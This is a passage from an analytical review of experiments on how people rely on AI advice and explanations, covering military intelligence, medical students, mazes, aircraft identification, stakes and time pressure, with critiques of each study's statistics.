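### A German exercise on the Khan Shaykhun attack

These participants were mostly members of the public with no stake in the answers. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, ran an experiment much closer to an analyst's job. They recruited 30 people through a German master's programme in intelligence and security studies, and analysed the results of 29, all serving soldiers. The material was 50 news articles about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, in which sarin killed at least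 86 people. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran said it had escaped when conventional bombs hit a rebel store.

About a third of the articles were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack in passing and a third were distractions, though all contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas". The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions, citing at least one source for each answer, and five more minutes to rate how likely various statements were. Fourteen used deepCOM, a tool based on a language model that answered questions in ordinary German and always gave references to the full text. It also summarised articles and highlighted names, places and dates. The other 15 used the same interface with a keyword search instead of the AI functions.

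Seven experienced military analysts did the same task using the keyword search with no time limit, taking nearly four hours on average, and their answers set the standard for scoring. This is a sensible substitute for ground truth when governments dispute what happened, but a high score means agreement with the experts and does not guarantee accuracy.

Soldiers with the AI scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 for those without it (p = 0.007). Their probability ratings were also closer to the experts' (an average gap of 0.85 against 1.04, p = 0.047). The gains were clearest on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured. Scores did not differ significantly on questions that called for an argument, but the AI may still be useful for these, because the answers took longer to write and some of the questions came near the end, when time was running out.

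The soldiers with the AI gave better answers than those without it, but they were no more confident in their sources. Nitzl and colleagues suspect that time pressure left both groups feeling that they had missed something, and the experts, who had no deadline, were more confident. But the soldiers were asked how confident they were given the quality of the information, and both groups had the same 50 articles, full of contradictory accounts. If they were judging the articles, those with the AI were right not to be more confident, because a better search tool does not make the articles more reliable.

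Two of the questions were trick questions: which other nations took part in the US air strike that followed the attack (none did), and what signs there were of a conventional explosion without a release of gas (the experts found none). DeepCOM's search got both wrong. According to Nitzl and colleagues, the model always finds some passage that might answer the question, so a user would see a wrong answer with a real reference beside it. The user could open the reference and see that the passage did not support the answer, but no single passage can show that no other country took part.

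The soldiers may have handled the two traps better than the tool did. Those with the AI outscored those without it on every question but one, so they did better on at least one of the traps. Having to cite a source for each answer may have led them to go back to the articles, but this is a guess, because Nitzl and colleagues do not report how often anyone opened a reference.

The exercise is good evidence that an AI tool can help people in intelligence work produce better answers in half an hour. But it compared AI with no AI, so it cannot isolate the effect of the citations. The tool combined search, summaries and highlighting, and the soldiers rated the summaries the most useful of the three. To measure the effect of the citations, researchers would have to give one group the full tool and another group the same answers and summaries without the citations.

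## Explanations when the AI is right and when it is wrong

In an experiment with Chinese medical students, AI explanations improved the students' answers on average. They helped when the AI was right but made students more likely to accept its mistakes when it was wrong. Because the researchers measured the two effects separately, we can estimate how accurate an AI must be before its explanations do more good than harm.

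### Fifteen patients

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a teaching hospital in Wuhan. Each student read about 15 patient cases and judged which of five medicines was right for each, for a total of 3,855 decisions. The cases came from a bank of 817 exam questions, each with one correct answer. In one question, a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack five years ago needs a drug to lower his blood fats.

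For each patient, students first divided 100 percentage points among the five medicines by how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and divided the points again. Half the students also saw the model's reasons. For the 68-year-old, these included a review of his blood results and an argument that a statin should come first.

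GPT-4o got 73.4% of the 817 questions right. The students had averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions without AI, so most of them could benefit from its advice. The researchers paid the students more for more accurate probabilities, and also donated more to patients with the nerve disease ALS when the students were more accurate.

Accuracy here is the final probability a student assigned to the correct medicine, so a student who gave it 80 of the 100 points scored 80%.

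| | Without explanation | With explanation | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (73% of cases) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| AI wrong (27% of cases) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so the average effect was positive:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 percentage points

A regression that allows for differences between students gives slightly smaller effects, of +6.0 and −4.4, and almost the same average.

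Students averaged about 71% with explanations and about 68% without them. A student who put all 100 points on the AI's answer every time would have averaged about 73%. The explanations therefore seem to have raised scores by bringing students closer to copying an AI that was better at the exam than they were. This improved accuracy, but it is a poor sign for verification, because someone who copies every answer catches no errors.

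### How good the AI has to be

As with the invented analyst's 100 questions, the average effect of explanations depends on q, the share of cases in which the AI is right:

q × 6.3 − (1 − q) × 4.9 percentage points

If the two effects stayed fixed, explanations would raise average accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 44% (4.9 ÷ 11.2) of the time.

The invented analyst needed an AI that was right 70% of the time. The figure is lower here partly because the students had five options. A student who rightly distrusts the AI's recommendation can still pick the wrong medicine from the other four, so a misleading explanation lowers accuracy less than it could with only two options.

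The 44% is also rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the harm runs from 1.8 to 8.0 points. Even if the benefit were exactly 6.3 points, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. The effects would probably also change with experience. People would presumably take an AI's explanations less seriously after repeatedly catching it in mistakes, and might take them more seriously after seeing it succeed hundreds of times.

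The calculation so far treats a point of accuracy as equally valuable in every case. Suppose instead that a point lost when the AI is wrong matters w times as much as a point gained when it is right. The benefit and harm then balance when

w = (0.73 × 6.3) ÷ (0.27 × 4.9) ≈ 3.5

With the same uncertainty about the harm, w could be anywhere from about 2 to 9. A high value is plausible in intelligence work, because a tool that has processed reports on many naval exercises may do well on the next exercise but badly on the first blockade, which the minister most needs to know about. If errors in such cases counted five times as much, the average effect of explanations would change from a gain of 3.3 points to a loss equivalent to about 2 points.

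### Why a wrong explanation persuades

Khanna and colleagues think the cause is that a language model's explanations are equally persuasive whether its answer is right or wrong. The model writes its reasons from the patient's details and its interpretation of them, and it can produce fluent medical prose for a right or wrong answer. People still treat a good explanation as a sign of a good answer, which is fairly sensible with human colleagues because they tend to hesitate and hedge when unsure.

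The researchers express this as a change to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In terms of odds, it says

odds on the AI's answer afterwards = odds before × q ÷ ((1 − q) ÷ 4) × exp(λ × quality of the explanation)

The middle part is the proper response to an AI that is right with probability q and spreads its errors evenly over the other four medicines. The last part is the added effect of the explanation, where λ is how strongly the person responds to explanations that seem good. Suppose a student gives medicine B a 30% chance and the AI recommends it. If q is 0.73, the student should raise that to about 82%. If the explanation then doubles those odds, the student will give B about 90%, whether or not B is correct.

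This account fits the results, but it relies on the assumption that the explanations were equally persuasive whether the AI was right or wrong, which nobody measured. Researchers could test this by asking doctors to rate how persuasive the explanations are without telling them which answers were right.

Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate the AI would have to be to justify each student's change of mind. Students who saw explanations treated the AI as if it were about 88% accurate when its answer was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. The paper's summary emphasizes that the first figure is 15 points above the AI's true accuracy. But students who saw no explanations also treated the AI as more accurate than it was, at 84% and 76%, so explanations account for only about four of the 15 points.

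Those figures also suggest that students could tell good advice from bad to some extent, and that explanations did not take this ability away. The gap between right and wrong advice was about eight points without explanations and nine with them. Khanna and colleagues instead conclude that explanations impaired discernment, because explanations increased the size of students' changes of mind more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. That is weak evidence, because when the AI was right, many students already agreed with it and had little left to change.

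*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested persuasion more directly by varying how persuasive an AI's written explanations were. People relied on the AI somewhat more when it gave explanations than when it gave only predictions, but accuracy stayed about the same however persuasive the explanations were. There was only preliminary evidence that the most persuasive ones made decisions worse. Having any explanation may matter more than how persuasively it is written.

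### The students who had been right

The harm fell mostly on students whose first answer was correct.

| Student's first answer | AI's answer | Final accuracy without explanation | Final accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The second row most closely matches the situation of an analyst who has good grounds to reject an AI's output. These students did 14 points worse when they saw explanations. Students in the third row, who had been wrong, did better by about the same amount.

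Even without an explanation, students in the second row finally gave a probability of only about 36% to an answer that had been their first choice. Across all cases where the AI was wrong, its recommendation alone changed the probability students gave to its answer by about 48 points on average, compared with about 56 points when an explanation was included. Most of the damage therefore came from the AI's answer, so hiding the explanation would have prevented only a small part of it.

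Khanna and colleagues also divided the students by ability and confidence. They report that explanations most harmed "humble experts", who were above average in their first answers but below average in confidence. When the AI was wrong, explanations cut this group's accuracy from 22.4% to 10.0%. "Overconfident novices" benefited most, gaining 14.9 points when the AI was right and losing 3.7 when it was wrong.

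Better students plausibly have more to lose from bad advice, since they are more likely to start with a correct answer. But these groups came from an exploratory analysis, and the "experts" were only the stronger half of a group of students. It is also unclear whether explanations hurt the humble experts overall. The results section reports a net loss of 0.7 points, while the discussion reports a gain of 1.0. The group's figures support the loss, but with a margin of error of nearly four points either way.

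The paper recommends showing explanations selectively, either only to weaker doctors or only when the AI is very confident. It estimates average gains of 4.7 and 4.4 points for these policies, compared with 3.3 for showing explanations to everyone. This comparison seems mistaken, because the first policy would give explanations to only half the students and the second would cover only 52% of cases, but the calculation applies the gains to everyone. Averaged over all cases, the gains are about 2.4 and 2.3 points, which is less than the 3.3 from always showing explanations. The AI's confidence also told doctors little about its accuracy, since the AI was right in 74.4% of high-confidence cases and 73.4% of cases overall.

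### Adding probabilities

A common suggestion is to show users how uncertain the AI is, so that they know when to be careful. Khanna and colleagues also tested this by showing half the students a single recommended medicine and the other half the AI's top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%.

| | AI right: without and with explanation | AI wrong: without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
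| One medicine | 89.0%, 95.6% | 10.4%, 7.3% |
| Two medicines with probabilities | 85.7%, 91.7% | 18.2%, 11.6% |

When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points if they also saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they didn't. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the probabilities backfired, perhaps because a convincing explanation makes a 70% chance feel like a certainty. But the 3.5-point difference has a margin of error of about six points, so it could easily be due to chance.

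The table supports a more favorable view of probabilities. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities were more accurate than those who saw only one medicine, with or without an explanation. When the AI was right, they were less accurate. Some of the advantage when the AI was wrong may have come from seeing a second medicine, which would sometimes have been the correct one. A tool for analysts could help in the same way by naming its second most likely interpretation, even if the probability beside it was not very informative.

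### Job applicants and health projects

Two studies outside medicine found a similar problem, with less benefit from the explanations to offset it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation* (2026), Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's suitability scores. Three of the scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

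People who saw explanations stayed closer to the bad scores than people who did not. Explanations had little effect on how closely people followed the accurate scores. The researchers had expected the explanations to expose the bad scores. If an explanation pointed to a candidate's work experience, for example, a reader could look at the CV and see that the algorithm had misjudged it.

Participants generally moved further from the bad scores than from the good ones, seemingly mainly because they were surprised when a score did not match their own impression. Hunsicker and colleagues found that explanations did not increase this surprise, even though everyone had the CVs and could have used them to correct the scores. People may not compare an explanation with the evidence just because they have both. Explanations did help people catch wrong answers to LSAT questions, but a suitability score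 is less clear-cut, and a plausible explanation of it is harder to refute.

The other study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), took place in a real competition. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, which runs contests for projects with a social purpose. They had 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screen 48 global health proposals. Some reviewers worked without AI, some saw pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons.

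In the press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) writes that, in a later version of the study, AI recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Adding reasons made people follow the AI more but did not improve decisions. People became especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, so they turned down more projects that an independent expert panel would have let through. The researchers say that the reasons suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly goes against the AI, by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

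This is the most direct statement in any of these studies that explanations replace checking. But Wright does not say how the researchers measured verification, and correct overrides could also drop if people checked just as much but found the AI's reasons more convincing than their own. The researchers also used another group's judgement to define a correct decision, since nobody yet knew which projects would succeed.

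The tendency to reject would matter in intelligence work. One plausible flaw is enough to justify dropping a proposal, whereas a case for keeping it has to be sound as a whole. An AI could as easily give a plausible reason to set aside the report about the hospital ship, such as that the source has been wrong before. An analyst who accepted that reason might never look at the report again.

### The average of 89 experiments

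The broader evidence is more favourable to transparency. *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) combined the results of 89 experiments on automated systems. According to the summary in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026), transparency reduced errors, made people faster, and improved trust, effective reliance and awareness of the situation. The possible drawback was people relying too much on the system when it was wrong.

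*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes the benefit of transparency as large for accuracy and medium for speed, which by the usual convention means roughly 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations. It also reports that transparency made people significantly more dependent on the automation. Wickens is an author of both papers.

These averages fit the results from Wuhan, where explanations also helped overall. Part of the gain may again come from people following a good system more closely. Pharmer and colleagues, for example, used a ship-steering aid that was right 87.5% of the time, partly so that people would not ignore it. With an AI that reliable, the effects measured on the medical students would produce an average gain of about 4.9 points, even though explanations would still make its errors more harmful.

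Extra reliance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the meta-analysis used a broad definition of transparency. In some experiments, people saw the raw data behind the automation's advice and could check the advice against it. In others, they saw confidence ratings or learned how the system worked. The average effect across these experiments is a poor guide to the effect of a paragraph of AI-written reasons.

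The type of transparency made a difference in Pharmer and colleagues' own experiments, in which psychology students steered a simulated ship away from collisions. In the first, the students learned that the aid took the rules of navigation into account. They followed its advice more often than people in an earlier study and kept the ships further apart, although the aid had also changed between the two studies. In the second, showing confidence ratings beside the advice did not help. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, also found that when people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions, greater transparency made them more accurate in accepting or rejecting the automation's advice, but confidence information did not.

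A smaller meta-analysis of ten studies by Rajabiyazdi did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a cancer detection task in which people did worse when they knew how accurate the AI was, because they relied on it too much.

### From prescriptions to intelligence reports

The direction of the two effects is the part of the Wuhan experiment most likely to apply to analysts. People checking facts about threatened animals and people rating job applicants also let more errors through when they had AI-written justifications. The tasks and groups differed, and there is no obvious reason why analysts would be immune. Their training in weighing sources might protect them somewhat, but nobody has run this experiment with them.

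The sizes of the effects do not carry over to intelligence analysis, because they come from one model, one exam and students who had not yet qualified. Today's models would probably get more of these exam questions right, which would make harmful explanations rarer. But an intelligence agency would still need to know how often the models misjudge a foreign navy to work out which side of the break-even point it is on.

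The students also had two advantages that analysts usually lack. They were told that the AI was right more than 70% of the time, and they learned the correct answer after each patient. By the fifth or sixth case, they could have noticed that a convincing explanation did not guarantee a correct answer. An analyst may wait months for a single correction, so the students' results could easily understate the problem.

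The two cases also differ in the risk of deception. Whoever wrote the exam had no reason to mislead anyone, and the patients' test results were accurate. In the naval case, the other side may have planted the announcement of an exercise for analysts to find. An AI could then give an honest explanation, citing a real report and quoting it correctly, and still be wrong. Even if explanations were much less persuasive when the model had made a mistake, that would not help here, because the fault would lie in the evidence.

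Analysts can look things up, but the students could not consult a textbook or order another test. They had only the patient's details, the AI's advice and their own knowledge. Explanations made them more certain even when the AI was wrong, and in a hospital or an agency this certainty might discourage people from checking further. The experiment could not test this because the students had nothing else to check.

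## How task difficulty and stakes change checking

The medical students had nothing to look up, so they could only believe the AI or doubt it. An analyst can usually open a source or run another search, but has to decide whether it is worth the time. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it. An explanation should then reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier, and do little otherwise. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze.

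### A line through the maze

Each maze had a start and four possible exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation in the form of a highlighted line along the AI's route from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

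The first experiment had 340 people and compared these groups at each size. Another 170 people then saw the route written in words beside the maze ("left, up, right, up..."). In a separate experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. The table shows how each change affected people's acceptance of wrong suggestions. Negative figures mean less overreliance.

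| Change | Maze | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no explanation | – | +3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation | Easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation | Medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation | Hard | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Highlighted line instead of written directions | Medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
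| Highlighted line instead of written directions | Hard | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | Hard | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |
| Highlighted line instead of no explanation, with bonuses | Hard | −2.47 | −3.36 to −1.72 |

The effects are coefficients from a statistical model, apparently on the log-odds scale. For someone who would otherwise accept half of the AI's wrong suggestions, an effect of −1.74 would reduce that to about 15%, and an effect of −0.93 would reduce it to about 28%. In the bonus experiment, the highlighted line had more than two and a half times the effect of a fifty-fold increase in pay.

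The written directions and the line both showed the AI's route, but people given the directions accepted about as many wrong suggestions as people given no explanation. Following a long list of turns through a maze is hard, perhaps as hard as solving the maze. The extra information helped only when people could check it at a glance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations reduce overreliance when a task is hard but not when it is easy. The benefit on hard mazes is well supported because it appeared in two experiments. The difference between hard mazes and smaller, easier ones is less certain, because the intervals overlap so much that explanations might have helped about equally at every size. There was also less overreliance to reduce on easy mazes, where people could see the way out themselves.

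A small follow-up made the errors as obvious as possible by turning the line blue from the point where the AI's route crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But a system that could detect where its own reasoning had failed would not need to give the wrong answer. Even the ordinary highlighted line was much better than most real explanations, because an unbroken line to an exit proves that the exit is right, whereas no paragraph about fuel and ammunition could prove that a navy is preparing for an exercise.

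In the last experiment, 76 people chose repeatedly between the suggestion alone for 100 credits and the suggestion with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower amount after each choice to find how much pay people would give up for the explanation. People gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted line on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted line than for written directions. They would pay to save effort, as the theory predicts, but only a little, since 19 credits were worth about 2 cents.

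### When a check is worth making

A simple formula makes it easier to see how different kinds of transparency affect this trade-off. A check is worth making when

q × d × L > c

Here q is the analyst's estimate of the chance that the output is wrong, and d is the chance that checking would find the error. L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the time and effort checking takes, measured in the same units as L.

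In a hypothetical example, an analyst thinks that 10% of a tool's summaries contain a serious error (q = 0.10) and that reading the sources would reveal 80% of those errors (d = 0.8). A missed error does 100 points of harm, and a check takes 6 points of time and effort. The expected benefit of a check is 0.10 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 points, more than the 6 it takes, so the analyst checks.

The tool's developers then add a fluent explanation to each summary. The analyst now thinks errors are half as likely, so the expected benefit of checking falls to 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 points and the analyst stops checking. If the summaries are as error-prone as before, each skipped check loses 2 points on average.

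Next, the developers add a pointer to the right passage for each claim, which halves the effort of a check to 3 points. The analyst expects a check to be worth 4 points, so they start checking again, even though they still overrate the summaries.

A pointer can also make checking less thorough, because it leads only to what the summary cites. If this lowers d from 0.8 to 0.5, the benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 points, which is too little to justify even the reduced effort. An analyst who doesn't realise this will keep checking and catch fewer errors than they expect.

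People don't explicitly do this calculation, and some check out of habit or because a supervisor insists. The formula also ignores the harm done when a check leads someone to reject a correct output. But it helps explain why difficulty can have conflicting effects. A harder question gives people more reason to skip the check, because it usually takes longer to check, which raises c, and its errors may be harder to recognise, which lowers d.

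At the same time, q may rise, because questions that are hard for people are often hard for AI too. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this by spreading the AI's errors evenly over long, medium and short routes. Facewise, by contrast, did the worst on the siblings' photos, where the officers most needed help. Analysts may therefore be most tempted to accept an output when they have the most reason to doubt it. This may partly explain why explanations did the most harm on complex answers in Irons and colleagues' document-checking experiment.

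### Explaining shapes in words

Whether an explanation saves effort also depends on how well its form suits the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the paper with the LSAT experiment, also used Raven's matrices, puzzles in which people choose the missing picture in a pattern of shapes from eight options. One hundred students did ten puzzles each and earned 10 shekels for each correct answer. Twenty worked without AI, and four groups of 20 each had a different kind of AI support. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles.

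When the AI was wrong, students who saw its probability for each option found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw a language model's written explanation. The difference across the four AI groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.055), so this is not strong evidence for showing probabilities.

The two groups also used different AIs. The group shown explanations got answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the group shown probabilities got answers from DCNet, a network trained on puzzles of this kind. To keep both AIs at 60% accuracy, the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group, so the wrong answers in the probability group may just have been easier to spot.

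On the LSAT questions, the recovery rate was 47.5% with explanations and 35.0% with probabilities. Students with explanations got 72.5% of those questions right overall, and they were the only group in either experiment to clearly beat the AI's 60%.

One likely reason for the reversal is that a student has to turn a sentence about rotating triangles back into shapes, much as people in the maze had to turn "left, up" back into a route. An LSAT explanation doesn't have to be converted this way because it is in the same form as the question.

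The probabilities differed too. On the shapes, DCNet often spread them over several options, which gave students an idea of what else might be right, whereas the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the LSAT.

The researchers' instructions to the language models may also have mattered. They asked the models to give the logic behind the best option for the shapes, but to write a sentence or two about every option for the LSAT. If students saw all of the LSAT text, they could compare the alternatives, which is closer to what ICD 203 requires of analysts than reading a case for a single answer.

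The paper concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, but acknowledges that its experiments cannot isolate the cause. It also reports an earlier test in which 27 students solved shape puzzles in three steps. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Seeing an explanation then increased their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%.

Probabilities might also help people decide which outputs to check. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the students had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than ten percentage points, and otherwise kept their own. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with the students' actual 60.5%. This is only a calculation on existing answers, and the rule depends on the probabilities being informative. If a tool gave a planted report a high probability, the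 analyst would be led to check other outputs instead.

### Identifying aircraft in seconds

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on difficulty in a national security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants gave an answer, saw advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants completed five easier rounds, then five harder ones.

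People switched more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points with AI advice and 4.1 points with human advice. Difficulty therefore seems to have made them rely more on advice from either source. These increases are small compared with the overall switching rate of 23%, perhaps because the task was hard from the start. In practice rounds with a clear picture and no time limit, people averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing.

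This is weak evidence about checking, because someone who switches answers may have looked at the aircraft again or may have just given in. The harder rounds also combined several changes, since the pictures hid more of the aircraft, the time limits were 10 or 7 seconds, and people may have been tired by then.

Some of the harder pictures completely hid one of the three identifying features. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that people could not verify the advice in those rounds. In the formula, d was close to zero, so neither an explanation nor a bonus could have made checking worthwhile.

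In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time, compared with about 18% for the other group. These estimates adjust for differences in practice scores, age and attitudes to AI, but not for the three years between the surveys, during which many people got used to chatbots.

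The reported rates at which the two groups rejected correct AI advice, about 44% and 45% of trials, probably include many people who already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592 trials for the general public, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45% ≈ 1,580). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which someone had already given the right answer and the AI agreed, and keeping that answer doesn't indicate distrust.

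The cadets also responded more than the young members of the public to a description of the adviser. They switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when testing was described as still under way, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be sensible at work, where a well-tested system is likely to be better. In the experiment, however, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so this transparency changed the cadets' reliance without helping them tell good advice from bad.

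### Small bonuses and real stakes

Larger rewards reduced overreliance in the maze tasks, but more recent experiments give less reason to think that high stakes will make people careful. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of imaginary creatures, with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of the 40 pictures. The low-stakes group was told the disease was mild and offered a bonus of £1.50, which it would start to lose if its accuracy fell below 75%. The high-stakes group was told the disease was life-threatening and offered £4.50, which it would start to lose below 90%.

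People in the high-stakes group spent longer on their decisions when they had the AI's advice, but they accepted more of its mistakes and were no more accurate overall. Johnson had predicted the opposite. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, the typical participant kept the right answer 42% of the time with low stakes and 33% with high stakes, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

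Taking longer seems to have helped only the low-stakes group, whose odds of keeping a right answer roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. For participants with more at stake, the odds ratio was 3.09 × 0.32, or almost exactly 1, so extra time neither helped nor harmed them. Johnson writes that these participants increasingly deferred to wrong advice the longer they took, which these figures don't support.

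It is also doubtful that Johnson raised the stakes in people's minds, because the median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups. The groups did have different targets, though, and the 90% target may have seemed out of reach. People who doubt what they see and need such a high score might well turn to the AI. Johnson similarly suggests that pressure can make people defer when they find it hard to confirm their own judgement.

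*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether stakes make people more likely to decline to answer when they are unsure. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, some of the 843 participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question.

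| | No AI: without and with stakes | AI available: without and with stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32%, 41% | 2%, 8% |
| Correct answers | 28%, 27% | 11%, 16% |
| Questions on which people asked the AI (out of six) | – | 5.27, 4.53 |

Financial stakes made people with AI somewhat more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. The result was similar when the advice appeared automatically, where stakes raised the share of declined questions from 1% to 7%. This matters for analysts because "we don't know" is sometimes the most useful answer they can give a minister.

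Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, report a similar pattern with reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. People who could consult an AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people and giving them feedback on each puzzle changed their overall performance, but wrong answers from the AI still made them less accurate.

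The sums in these experiments were small. For example, someone who got all six film questions wrong lost 60 cents. But even a large bonus would differ from an analyst's stakes, because participants can expect the experimenter to know the right answer and pay them accordingly. When an analyst passes on a wrong summary, the error may never be discovered.

In the formula, the loss to the country can therefore be very different from the loss to the analyst. Suppose the analyst loses 100 points if somebody discovers an error, but only one error in ten is discovered. The analyst's expected loss from an error is then 10 points, and a check that uses 6 points brings an expected benefit of only 0.10 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.8. Professional pride and concern for the people affected would raise that benefit, perhaps by a lot, but none of these experiments measured how much.

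People also tend to mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, and many experiments penalize mistakes only by withholding a bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues give this as one reason their results may not apply to high-stakes decisions. In an intelligence agency, fear of a disaster might make analysts check more. But if managers blame analysts more for overruling an approved tool than for following it, the same fear could make analysts check less.

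### When high stakes come with a deadline

A bonus raises the value of a right answer but not the value of the time spent checking. At work, high stakes often come with a deadline, which makes that time more valuable because the analyst has less of it for other tasks. In the invented example with both the explanation and the pointer, a check brought a benefit of 4 points and took time worth 3. If the question becomes twice as important, the benefit rises to 8 points. If the deadline also triples the value of the analyst's time, the check takes time worth 9 points, so the analyst skips it even though the question is more important.

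Most direct evidence on time pressure comes from outside intelligence work. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants made estimates from pathology images with AI advice. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it.

A companion paper, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), reports no significant overall effect of time pressure on accuracy. But when people abandoned a correct estimate for the AI's wrong one, their answers were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. There were only 38 such cases, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

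It can be reasonable for people to rely more on an AI when they are in a hurry. Shaw and Nave found that an accurate AI made up for some of what people lost through time pressure, while a faulty one made them less accurate whether or not they were rushed. The German soldiers who had 25 minutes to read about Khan Shaykhun also did better with an AI tool than without one. But a deadline leaves people less time to find out whether their AI is accurate.

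Pressure can also lead people to reject a correct output. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it with their own incorrect identification. The crew already had strong reasons to identify the aircraft correctly, so a stronger incentive would hardly have helped.

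AI can create time pressure as well as relieve it. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to identify targets about as well as a unit of more than 2,000 had during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, the software reportedly got information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Software may be able to safely take over some of the work done by the people it replaced. But if commanders use the time saved to go through more targets, the remaining staff will have more outputs to check and less time for each.

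## AI influence on judgements that have no known right answer

Every maze in the experiments had one correct exit and every aircraft was either friendly or hostile, so the researchers could count how often people followed bad advice. They couldn't do the same for judgements about an admiral's intentions. To judge whether a navy is preparing for an exercise or a blockade, an analyst makes many smaller choices, such as which past exercises to compare the current activity with and how much to believe a human source who has been wrong before. Two competent analysts can make these choices differently without either being mistaken, so it makes little sense to call an AI's influence on them overreliance.

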